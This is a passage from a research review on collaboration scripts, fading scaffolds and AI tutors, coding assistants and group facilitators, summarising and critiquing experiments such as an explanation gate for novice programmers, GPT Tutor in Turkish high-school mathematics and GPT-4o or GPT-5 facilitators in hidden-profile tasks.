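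Wecker, Kollar and colleagues (2010), in *Fostering online search competence and domain-specific knowledge in inquiry classrooms*, therefore tested a script over three and a half weeks of biology lessons. Pairs of ninth-graders searched the web for evidence about genetically modified crops. The script gave the partners different tasks. For example, one suggested search terms while the other recalled what they were looking for and judged whether the terms would find it. The researchers assigned two classes to each condition, 131 students in all. In the fading condition, the prompts shrank in stages as pairs visited more websites, first to the names of the steps and then to a heading.

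The table gives average scores. The knowledge test had a maximum of 18 points.

| | No script | Permanent script | Fading script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search skill before | 3.46 | 3.03 | 3.59 |
| Search skill after | 2.65 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Knowledge of genetics after | 3.58 | 4.54 | 3.14 |

Both scripts taught search skill and led to higher scores on it than no script did. Students scored about equally well whether or not the script was faded. Much of the advantage over unscripted students came from a fall in the unscripted students' own scores. The test also asked students to describe how they would search, so it did not measure how well they actually searched.

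Only the permanent script clearly improved students' knowledge of genetics. Students with the fading script scored lowest, but the difference between them and unscripted students could be due to chance. Each condition had just two classes, and there were large differences between classes, so a good or bad teacher could explain some of these results.

The schedule itself may have been a problem, because the software withdrew prompts based on how many websites students had visited, regardless of how well they had used them. A pair that clicked carelessly from page to page would have lost its prompts sooner than a pair that read one page thoroughly, so the students who most needed help could have been the first to lose it.

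Other experiments also give little support to fading alone. Fischer and colleagues report that fading had no positive effect in *The Myth of Over-scripting* (Stegmann, Mu and colleagues, 2011), where nothing else ensured that learners kept using the strategy. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Bouyias and Demetriadis in which fading made no significant difference to what students learned about the subject, while peer monitoring was associated with more learning. They suggest that the students had found the script's model of argument easy to grasp. If so, the students had little left to learn from the prompts, and removing them could not have made much difference.

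Research on other scaffolds is just as mixed. Wecker and colleagues cite two experiments by Detlev Leutner, one in which fading was beneficial and another in which performance fell as help faded. In a study by Lee and Songer, students' scientific explanations got worse while the help was fading, and a later test showed no benefit.

### What larger syntheses found

Two early meta-analyses by Brian Belland and colleagues pooled studies of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, most of it outside scripted group work. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) combined 35 studies and found that scaffolds worked better when they changed with performance than when they faded, or were gradually withdrawn, on a fixed schedule. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM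 Education* (2015) found larger effects for scaffolds that never faded than for those that faded on a schedule. Whether a scaffold faded accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The team advised designers to avoid fixed fading.

The full analysis did not bear this out. Belland, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, covered 144 experiments with 333 outcomes and found an average effect of 0.46 compared with no scaffold. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the scaffold changed or on what made it change. *Computer-Based Scaffolding Strategy* gives the figures:

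| What made the scaffold change | Outcomes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | 63 | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| A fixed schedule | 13 | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The learner's choice | 41 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Nothing (it stayed the same) | 216 | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

Fixed schedules went from being the worst option to having the highest average, but with only 13 outcomes, a few new studies could have caused the reversal. Neither the early warning against them nor their later lead is strong evidence.

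The table is also weaker evidence about fading than it seems, because a scaffold can change by adding help rather than removing it. Of the 117 outcomes in the first three rows, 62 came from scaffolds that only added help, 43 from scaffolds that both added and removed it, and just 12 from scaffolds that only removed it. Those 12 had an average effect of 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.87, so fading could be slightly worse than leaving a scaffold alone or considerably better.

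These comparisons are also between studies with different students and tasks, and most of the studies were not designed to test fading. Still, the results count against the claim that a scaffold that never changes usually leads to weaker learning through overscripting. If that were common, the 216 outcomes in the last row should have been noticeably worse than the rest.

### Scripts that adjust to people

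Few researchers have tested collaboration scripts that adjust to a group's performance instead of following a timetable. *Extending a virtual chemistry laboratory with a collaboration script* (Tsovaltzi, Rummel and colleagues, 2010) describes software that guides students through the stages of an experiment. An earlier paper, Tsovaltzi, Rummel and Pinkwart (2008), reports a small comparison in which pairs who got adaptive feedback tended to improve their collaboration and be more motivated than pairs who did not. The evidence was qualitative, and with so few pairs, differences between the students could easily explain the result.

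The same team's *Learning Chemistry through Collaboration* (2008) describes a "Wizard-of-Oz" study of adaptive support, in which a hidden person did some of the computer's work. Such a study can show whether well-timed help is useful, but software would have to match that person's judgement to provide the same help.

Jiao and colleagues report higher learning gains in a 2017 chemistry study that used an automatically adjusting script, but this doesn't establish that the adjustment caused the gains. They also mention a 2025 review of fading and adjustable scripts by Cai and colleagues, which covered only 11 studies.

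Scripts that learners adjust themselves seem to suit those who already regulate their own learning well, so they may least suit the people who depend most on the script. Overall, however, Belland and colleagues' full analysis found that scaffolds worked about equally well whether they changed according to the learner's performance or the learner's choice. The meta-analysis of simulation-based learning did find a difference.

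### Why people fall back

Suppose the payment team has used its form for six investigations. Its manager then removes the line where the team has to enter a fact that does not fit, and in the seventh investigation nobody looks for one.

People who don't reason independently after guidance is withdrawn may never have learned to. If the operations engineer had always filled the blank with the first harmless detail in the logs, the form appeared to record a search that never took place. In that case, removing the line revealed a failure that already existed, and removing it more gradually would not have helped. The engineer needed to see someone test a cause properly, or to have a partner who rejected useless answers.

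Or they may have learned the step, but not securely. The engineer may have been sincerely looking for awkward facts but still needed the blank as a reminder. If so, the manager removed it too soon, and a few more investigations with it, or a colleague who asked "does anything not fit?", might have been enough. Peer monitoring can help with both problems, which may be why it worked where a timetable alone did not.

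Wecker and Fischer found that students did fewer steps even with a full script. This suggests a third possibility, that people know what to do but have stopped bothering, in which case more practice would not fix the problem.

A manager could distinguish these cases, which a fixed schedule treats alike, by hiding the line for one investigation and asking for the missing fact afterwards. Engineers who find it at once had the skill but did not think or care to use it, while those who cannot find it need teaching.

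### AI tutors that reduce their help

A language model could make performance rules more practical for open discussions. It can assess whether the fact the engineer wrote down counts against the explanation, rather than only checking that the blank is filled in. The model could then withhold a prompt, check whether anyone does the step without it, and restore it if nobody does. Jiao and colleagues recommend research on AI-driven scripts of this kind, but their review contains no evidence that such scripts make people more independent.

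To test the idea, researchers would have to compare two tutors that differ only in whether their help fades, then give everyone an unaided test. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of second-language writers, compares coaching messages that an AI system writes for each learner's essay with ready-made messages, using the same rules to decide when a message appears. It measures outcomes after the coaching but does not vary how quickly the help fades. The study can therefore show which kind of coaching leads to better results afterwards, but not whether gradual withdrawal would have improved them.

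The experiments on fading scripts are a reason to add a third version, in which a partner checks the learner's steps while the AI tutor reduces its help. If only that version led to better unaided work, the partner's checks would matter more than the timetable for reducing help. The AI tutor could also do the checking itself, but the learner would still be relying on it, so the unaided test would have to come after the checks had also stopped.

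## Whether AI tutors and coding assistants repeat the problem

Someone who works alone with an AI assistant has no partner to disagree with and often no steps to follow, because the assistant can supply the answer. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, counts this as overscripting too. On this view, a programmer who clicks "Accept Changes" on code they haven't read is following a script so complete that it leaves them nothing to work out.

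### Code that novices could not repair

The argument uses a distinction between offloading and outsourcing that Paul Kirschner made in a January 2026 blog post. As Sankaranarayanan explains it, people offload when they give a tool the work surrounding a problem, such as remembering a programming language's punctuation, and outsource when they give it the problem itself. Experienced developers know the difference, but novices can't yet tell a program's syntax from its logic, so they may hand over both without noticing. In the payment case, an engineer who asks an assistant to sort the logs by time is offloading, while one who asks it for the cause is outsourcing.

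Sankaranarayanan expected outsourcing to leave people with "epistemic debt", a gap between a program's complexity and its owner's understanding of it. The experiment's 78 participants were 53 undergraduates in computing and related subjects and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the tool for building web pages that the task required. They had 90 minutes to build an app in which students enrol in courses that don't clash.

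Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The manual group had React's official documentation and no AI. The unrestricted group could ask Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code and insert it with one click. The third group used the same model but had to explain the code before inserting it, a requirement Sankaranarayanan calls an explanation gate.

Afterwards, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and planted a bug in everyone's app by removing the code that waited for the database and the code that undid an enrolment if the database rejected it. A course would appear on a student's list, then vanish when the student refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

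| | Manual | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the app (12 automatic checks) | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| "Active thinking" during building | 88.4 min | 18.5 min | 36.3 min |
| Repaired the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups built apps of similar quality, but 62 per cent of those who had explained their code could repair it, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in a hundred experiments.

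In the unrestricted group, the six people who repaired the bug had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times while building, compared with 0.4 times for the twenty who failed. Asking may have helped them understand the code, or people who already understood more may have been more likely to ask.

### A strict script that helped

Any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters triggered the gate, which blocked the insertion and opened a window asking the participant to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates", or changes to the data the app tracks. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the explanation from 1 to 5. An explanation that only restated the code got a 1, and one that described how the code's parts worked together got a 3, which was enough to pass. Participants who scored lower got two or three guiding questions and had to try again. If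 a participant edited the file directly to get around the gate, the software undid the change.

On average, participants encountered the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it each time. Most rejected explanations repeated the request or the names in the code without explaining why anything happened. The gate took a median of 14.2 minutes, and 72 per cent of participants at first found it annoying or obstructive.

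The remedy for what Sankaranarayanan calls overscripting was another script, one strict enough to belong at the top of Dillenbourg's scale of coercion. If too much prescription had caused the unrestricted group's problems, adding more should have made them worse.

A script prescribes an activity, which people can do with or without thinking, whereas an answer removes the activity. Someone filling in the payment form has to write down a fact that doesn't fit, even if they choose a useless one, but someone who pastes in an assistant's diagnosis never has to look for such a fact.

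Only one of the three mechanisms that critics of scripts propose applies well to AI answers. People who ask for code miss mistakes they could have learned from. The other two mechanisms, overloaded attention and loss of control, explain little, because people who ask for code don't have to follow complicated instructions and decide for themselves when to ask. Script theory fits even less well, because these novices knew almost nothing about React, so the generated code had little knowledge to block.

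Accepting an answer unread still fits the general definition of overscripting, but the label is misleading, mainly because it suggests that the person needs fewer instructions. Cognitive load researchers would call the generated code a worked example. Novices learn well from worked examples if they study them, and the gate made people study the code.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much participants understood. The gate's questions repeatedly covered how the code handled state updates, and the planted bug was a faulty state update. One of Sankaranarayanan's examples of a barely passing explanation even describes the waiting instruction that the bug removed. Among people in the gate group who repaired the bug, 64 per cent said the gate was the only reason they had known where to look. They may therefore have learned about this particular fault from the gate. A bug in the part of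 the app that detects clashing courses would have better tested what else they had learned.

The gate also gave people more time with the code. They spent 36.3 minutes actively thinking, almost twice the unrestricted group's total, although this includes their time at the gate. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself might have helped. Another group that had to look at the code for fourteen minutes without explaining it would have shown whether the explanations mattered.

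The manual group's result is hard to compare with the others. They had met only 42 per cent of the requirements when their 90 minutes ran out. Sankaranarayanan reports checking beforehand that enrolment worked in the two AI groups' programs, but reports no such check for the manual group, so some people in that group may have been repairing a smaller or unfinished program.

Sankaranarayanan also turns epistemic debt into a number:

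*debt* = average score for the app − percentage of the group who repaired the bug

This gives 69.3 points for the unrestricted group, 27.6 for the gate group and −4.0 for the manual group. But the formula subtracts the percentage of people who passed from the mean quality score of the apps, so the result has no clear meaning. An easier bug would have reduced every group's debt without anyone understanding more, and a group that built nothing and repaired nothing would have no debt. The repair counts are more informative on their own.

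### Two tutors in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on whether the way an AI tutor responds affects what students can do without it. The experiment involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. The teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam on similar ones without books or computers.

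The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to help students solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with stricter instructions. It had to ask students to show their work before it helped, give as little information as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes.

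An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the full estimates. Converted to scores out of 100, and adjusted for students' previous grades and other differences, they are:

| | Textbooks and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with books, a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor had no clear effect on exam scores, and the margin of error rules out an average gain of much more than two points.

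Students seem to have used GPT Base to copy answers. They most often just asked for the solution, while students with GPT Tutor wrote more messages and increasingly tried the problems themselves. When Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores. Arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as errors of logic did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught arithmetic errors more easily.

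GPT Base's wrong answers do not seem to explain the loss. If they did, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base had solved with faulty logic, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. But their analysis doesn't establish that a perfectly accurate chatbot would do the same harm. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

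The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and GPT Base did not. Part of GPT Tutor's advantage may have come from giving accurate help. A third tutor, with the solutions but no rule against revealing them, would have separated the effect of accuracy from that of withholding answers.

GPT Tutor resembles a collaboration script more than GPT Base does, because it gave students hints about the next step and left them to carry it out. Students who used it avoided harm and more than doubled their practice scores, but they then did no better than students who had practised alone with a textbook. With the hints, they may have skipped work that the textbook group had to do for themselves, such as deciding how to begin. No version of the tutor reduced its help from session to session, so the experiment does not show whether fading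 would have turned the practice gains into learning.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said the team had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The study measured short-term results at one school, when chatbots were still new to students.

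### Developers learning a new library

Professional developers can lose the same opportunity to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had used the programming language Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

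The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, but all 26 of its members completed both programs, while four people in the other group did not.

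The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The result is the best evidence so far that AI users miss out on mistakes they could learn from, though the experiment did not directly vary the number of errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

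| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it for all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code, then questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
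| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

Weighted by the number of people, the last three rows average about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI, and the first three average about 33 per cent. The two people with the highest scores began much like those who delegated everything, by asking for code and putting it into their programs, but they then asked questions until they understood it. This supports the idea that generated code can work as a worked example.

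The third row shows that people can interact with an assistant a lot without thinking much. Those four people sent it between 5 and 15 messages, took longer than anyone else and learned least, because they asked it to fix their errors without asking what had caused them.

These comparisons can't show that one way of using AI causes better learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which gave people little reason to stop and read. Many jobs create the same pressure, but a developer who has a week to learn a library might use an assistant differently.

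Keeping people from using AI was surprisingly hard. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Experience offers only partial protection. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with AI scored lower on average at every level of coding experience, although everyone was new to Trio. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to understanding it less well and feeling less ownership of it. The study describes working well with AI as a trainable skill that senior developers don't reliably have. It also found that developers can understand code through conventions they share with their team, without reading every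 line.

AI-written code does not always harm learning. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, includes a 2023 randomised trial of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, with learners aged 10 to 17. Codex helped them complete more of their tasks and did not harm their later work by hand.

### A tutor that raised unaided scores

GPT Tutor only prevented a loss, but a structured AI tutor can also improve how people later perform without it. In an online experiment reported in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), adults tried two mathematics problems like those in US college entrance tests, such as finding the average speed of a round trip. After each attempt, some had a five-minute chat with "Bob", a tutor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Bob gave feedback, hints and follow-up questions rather than simply handing over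 solutions. Everyone then played Tetris for a minute and tried two similar problems, with different numbers, without help.

People who had talked to the tutor, Bob, got about 59 per cent of the final problems right, compared with about 42 per cent for people who had no help. A third group chatted with two simulated classmates, one who made arithmetic mistakes and one who misunderstood concepts, and got 48 per cent. A fourth group had both the tutor and the classmates and got 65 per cent. The tutor's advantage over no help was statistically significant, but the classmates' advantage over no help and the improvement from adding them to the tutor were not.

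Kumar and colleagues gave the people without a tutor no lesson, feedback or extra time before the next problem. The result shows that five minutes with Bob was better than nothing, but a written solution or a short video might have helped as much. Bastani and colleagues set a harder test for GPT Tutor by comparing it with practice from a textbook.

The statistics also warrant caution. The researchers recruited 614 people but excluded almost half for failing checks on attention and authenticity, perhaps because many were automated agents. The analysis they had planned did not work with so little data, so they used a simpler one and called it exploratory. The figures imply that this simpler analysis treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

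Still, Bob, like the explanation gate and GPT Tutor, required people to attempt a problem or explain something before they got more help, and they could not finish merely by asking for the answer. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examines AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, under rules that prohibited the AI from substituting its answers for the students' own and directed it towards strategy and reflection. It similarly concludes that AI can help students regulate their learning under such rules.

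### Older models and newer ones

These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, all of which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger models. The 51 per cent accuracy of GPT Base is the most dated figure, because current models rarely fail at school mathematics.

Better models could improve or worsen the results. Accurate answers would give students sounder material to study, and a tutor that correctly identifies a student's mistake can choose a better hint. But people have less reason to check reliable answers, and students who copied from GPT-4 when it was wrong half the time seem unlikely to read more carefully with a model that is nearly always right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but it compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4,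 which covers only a small part of the progress since ChatGPT-3.5.

People also use the models differently now. Shen and Tamkin noticed that some people spent several minutes writing a question to the chat assistant, rereading the task as they did so, and suggest that this helped them learn. Their experiment did not include coding agents, which carry out whole tasks themselves and so need fewer questions, but they expect larger losses in learning with agents.

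Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education by November, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies tested AI that students used in US schools, and the review advises against generalising widely from the findings.

### Study modes

AI companies have responded to worries about copied answers with modes meant to teach. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that replies with guiding questions, hints and quizzes. It adjusts to the student's level by asking questions and, if the student lets it remember them, by using earlier conversations. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced that Google was bringing a similar feature, Guided Learning, to its search engine and Google Classroom. Anthropic mentions Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code, its coding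 agent. The newest ChatGPT feature goes further by refusing to do teenagers' homework, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*.

The companies describe on their own pages how they want these modes to affect people's thinking. OpenAI wrote study mode's instructions with teachers and education specialists. It says the instructions require the model to encourage students to take an active part, keep cognitive load manageable, help students reflect on their own thinking, foster curiosity and give feedback they can use. Anthropic states a more general aim, that AI assistance should let people work more efficiently while developing new skills.

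These rules apply only in study mode. At launch, OpenAI relied on instructions that the model receives along with the student's messages. It warned that the model's behaviour would be inconsistent and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Its help page still says that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. Ordinary assistants mostly do what the user asks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a good mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results.

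Students can also switch study mode off mid-conversation. People in Sankaranarayanan's experiment could not switch off the gate, and students with GPT Tutor could not change to GPT Base, so neither experiment shows what happens when people can easily switch to getting plain answers. The switch gives students control over their own work, but those who want to finish quickly are likely to use it, and in the Turkish school the students who asked for answers did not realise that doing so had harmed their learning.

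A study mode is closer to overscripting in Dillenbourg's sense than a chatbot that hands over answers is. OpenAI advertises "step by step guidance instead of quick answers", and scripts also prescribe steps. A student who could plan a whole proof may instead have to answer a series of small questions whose answers the tutor already has, and end up following the tutor's plan. Adjusting to the student's level should prevent this if the model estimates that level correctly. In its announcement, OpenAI quotes students who liked study mode and promises longer studies, but reports no test of what students could do afterwards without it. Such a test should include students who could already solve the problems, since unnecessary steps could hurt them most.

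## Whether AI assistants that guide teams crowd out group reasoning

An AI system can join a team's discussion as a facilitator or as a peer that contributes ideas like any other member. Either could crowd out the team's reasoning. A peer may offer an idea before anyone else has had time to think of one, and a facilitator may take over the job of noticing that nobody has questioned an explanation. To show this, an experiment would have to find that people propose, question or justify less with the AI than without it. Most experiments so far have measured the group's decision or score and inferred the reasoning from that.

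### A peer and a facilitator in the same escape rooms

Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles*, compared a peer agent with a facilitator agent. They recruited 24 people at a Honda research institute in California, in six groups of four whose members already knew each other. Each group spent up to 20 minutes in each of three digital escape rooms, one without AI, one with the peer, Ava, and one with the facilitator, Fiona. Each room had three puzzles worth five points each. The clues were split between two screens, so members had to talk to combine them.

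Fiona gave teams steps for organising their work. It first suggested that members think alone, then in pairs, then all together, and later told them to divide up the remaining clues. It also gave time reminders and summarised the recent discussion every few minutes. Ava gave partial answers. Every three minutes it said "I have a thought!" and read out an idea that OpenAI's o3 model had written in advance and a smaller model had adapted to the conversation. Members could also type questions to it. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the models of the time could not solve, and only half of Ava's ideas connected the right clues.

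Groups scored significantly lower with Ava than with Fiona. Neither agent's scores differed significantly from those without AI (*p* = 0.07 in both cases), but six groups are too few to rule out a real difference. The published figures of 14.5 for Fiona, 9.3 for no AI and 4.7 for Ava are average ranks among the 18 sessions, with higher ranks for higher scores. They are not points out of 15, so they do not show how many more puzzles groups solved in one condition than in another.

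Members found sessions with Ava more demanding than the others, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. But they rated Ava better for the team's coordination and did not credit Fiona for their scores.

The interviews suggest how a peer might displace reasoning. Ava sometimes helped, for example by decoding Morse code or offering a hint when a group was stuck. But eight of the 24 people said its confident suggestions encouraged them to rely on it, even though it gave no reasons. One said, "I just trusted her completely." Three of the six groups began to work through Ava's ideas together instead of dividing up the puzzles and forming their own. Seven people said dealing with Ava made them less involved with the group, and some typed questions to it without telling the others.

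Twenty of the 24 people forgot or ignored Fiona as time ran short, so its guidance can't have displaced much of their reasoning. But the two groups that had Fiona in their first session treated its suggestions almost like "rules", and often kept to the same way of working in later sessions. They may have learned a useful habit, or followed a procedure without considering whether it suited the next room. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues drew their conclusions about reasoning from interviews and observation notes, and did not count how often members proposed or challenged ideas.

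A peer agent built on a current model might solve such puzzles outright, which would raise scores but give members even less reason to work anything out themselves.

### A teammate that took over the organising

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, studied reliance on a peer agent through what people wrote. They asked 179 undergraduates to rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by their value for surviving on the moon or in a cold wilderness. Half of the 74 teams had three students, and the other half had two students and OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to work towards a solution with its teammates, share insights and be friendly. In practice it supplied both answers and steps, proposing ways to sort the items, arguing for particular priorities and repeatedly asking the others to agree.

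The researchers used one program to count words in categories such as social and analytical language, and another to measure how closely each message resembled earlier ones. GPT-4's messages were nearly three times as long as the students' and more repetitive. It also used more language associated with leadership. Social language made up 12.6 per cent of the words written by students who worked with GPT-4, compared with 9.6 per cent for students in all-human teams.

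Choi and colleagues concluded that students with an AI teammate reasoned less and deferred to it more. They based this on the transcripts, in which students treated GPT-4 as a "secretary". Students asked it to "go over the list one more time", which is offloading in Kirschner's terms, but they also asked it whether an item was important, which is outsourcing.

The word counts don't show the same loss. Students' scores for analytical language were almost identical with GPT-4 (31.8) and without it (32.9). The increase in social language may partly reflect requests to the AI, since words such as "please" and "tell" probably count as social. The test also treated more than 2,600 messages as independent, although they came from 74 teams. The paper reports no scores for the rankings, so it is unclear whether deferring to GPT-4 improved or worsened them.

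### Getting everyone's facts into the discussion

A facilitator agent seems most likely to help when members know different things. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which each person gets only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. The payment case has the same structure.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the 30 facts about the cities. Each member's share favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron. The researchers randomly gave groups no facilitator, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, a sixth person as facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator knew any of the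 facts. Both had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and often addressed people who had said little.

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, an effect of 0.61 standard deviations. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of those without a facilitator. But only 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

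In 63 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, the facts raised in discussion favoured Eldoron, yet many of these groups chose another city. Many groups without a facilitator did the same, which suggests that GPT-4o neither replaced the weighing of facts nor prompted it. Similarly, a rule that everyone shares a fact might lead the support agent to mention the discount email, but no one might connect it with the release.

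A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, again with some facts known only to one member. After new messages, their facilitator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly. It posted only if the best option scored above 70, rather than on a schedule. Some groups shared one facilitator, while in others each member had a private one.

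These interventions are mostly rules for how group members talk. The devil's advocate comes closer to supplying content because it proposes another candidate, but it had no information about which candidate was right. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with either kind of facilitator, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without one.

Part of this gain came from groups agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether or not it was the correct one. The published odds ratios imply the following counts for the 46 groups in each condition.

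| Final votes | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The proportion of unanimous groups that were right hardly changed, from 65 per cent without a facilitator to 70 per cent with private ones and 68 per cent with a shared one. Each kind of facilitator led to 11 more groups agreeing on the right candidate and only three or four more agreeing on a wrong one, so the extra agreement was not simply random. Members may have weighed the evidence better, or a lone dissenter may more often have joined two people who were already right. The number of individual members who voted correctly would help to distinguish between these explanations.

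The discussions show little sign of crowding out. Córdova and colleagues coded all 3,655 human messages by hand, and groups wrote about as many with a facilitator as without. With a shared facilitator, members revealed more private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average against 1.7) and made 35 per cent fewer vague remarks. They also wrote 54 per cent more messages about how the group should decide, though one would expect fewer if the AI had taken over the organising. But there were no separate codes for challenges or justifications, so Córdova and colleagues measured how groups shared information and coordinated, and could only infer how well they reasoned.

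Several differences could explain why this facilitator improved decisions and GPT-4o did not. The facilitator ran on a newer model, posted only when a message seemed useful, and challenged early agreement. The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group did not start with a shared preference for the wrong one. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the members of about 90 per cent of groups all reported the same decision, which left little to gain from more agreement.

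### A charity budget with little disagreement

Many group decisions have no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. They had five minutes to discuss each set of three charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout. The paper reports 879 participants across two studies, about 3 per cent of whom took part twice.

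The larger study had 675 participants, and every group completed three rounds in random order. One round had no facilitator, and the other two had different facilitators, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator summarised views and pointed out where they overlapped. The other looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and responded with a question or a nudge. Both supplied talk rules and were instructed not to introduce ideas of their own.

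Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the problem-spotter. The median group without a facilitator reached 100, which left little room for improvement.

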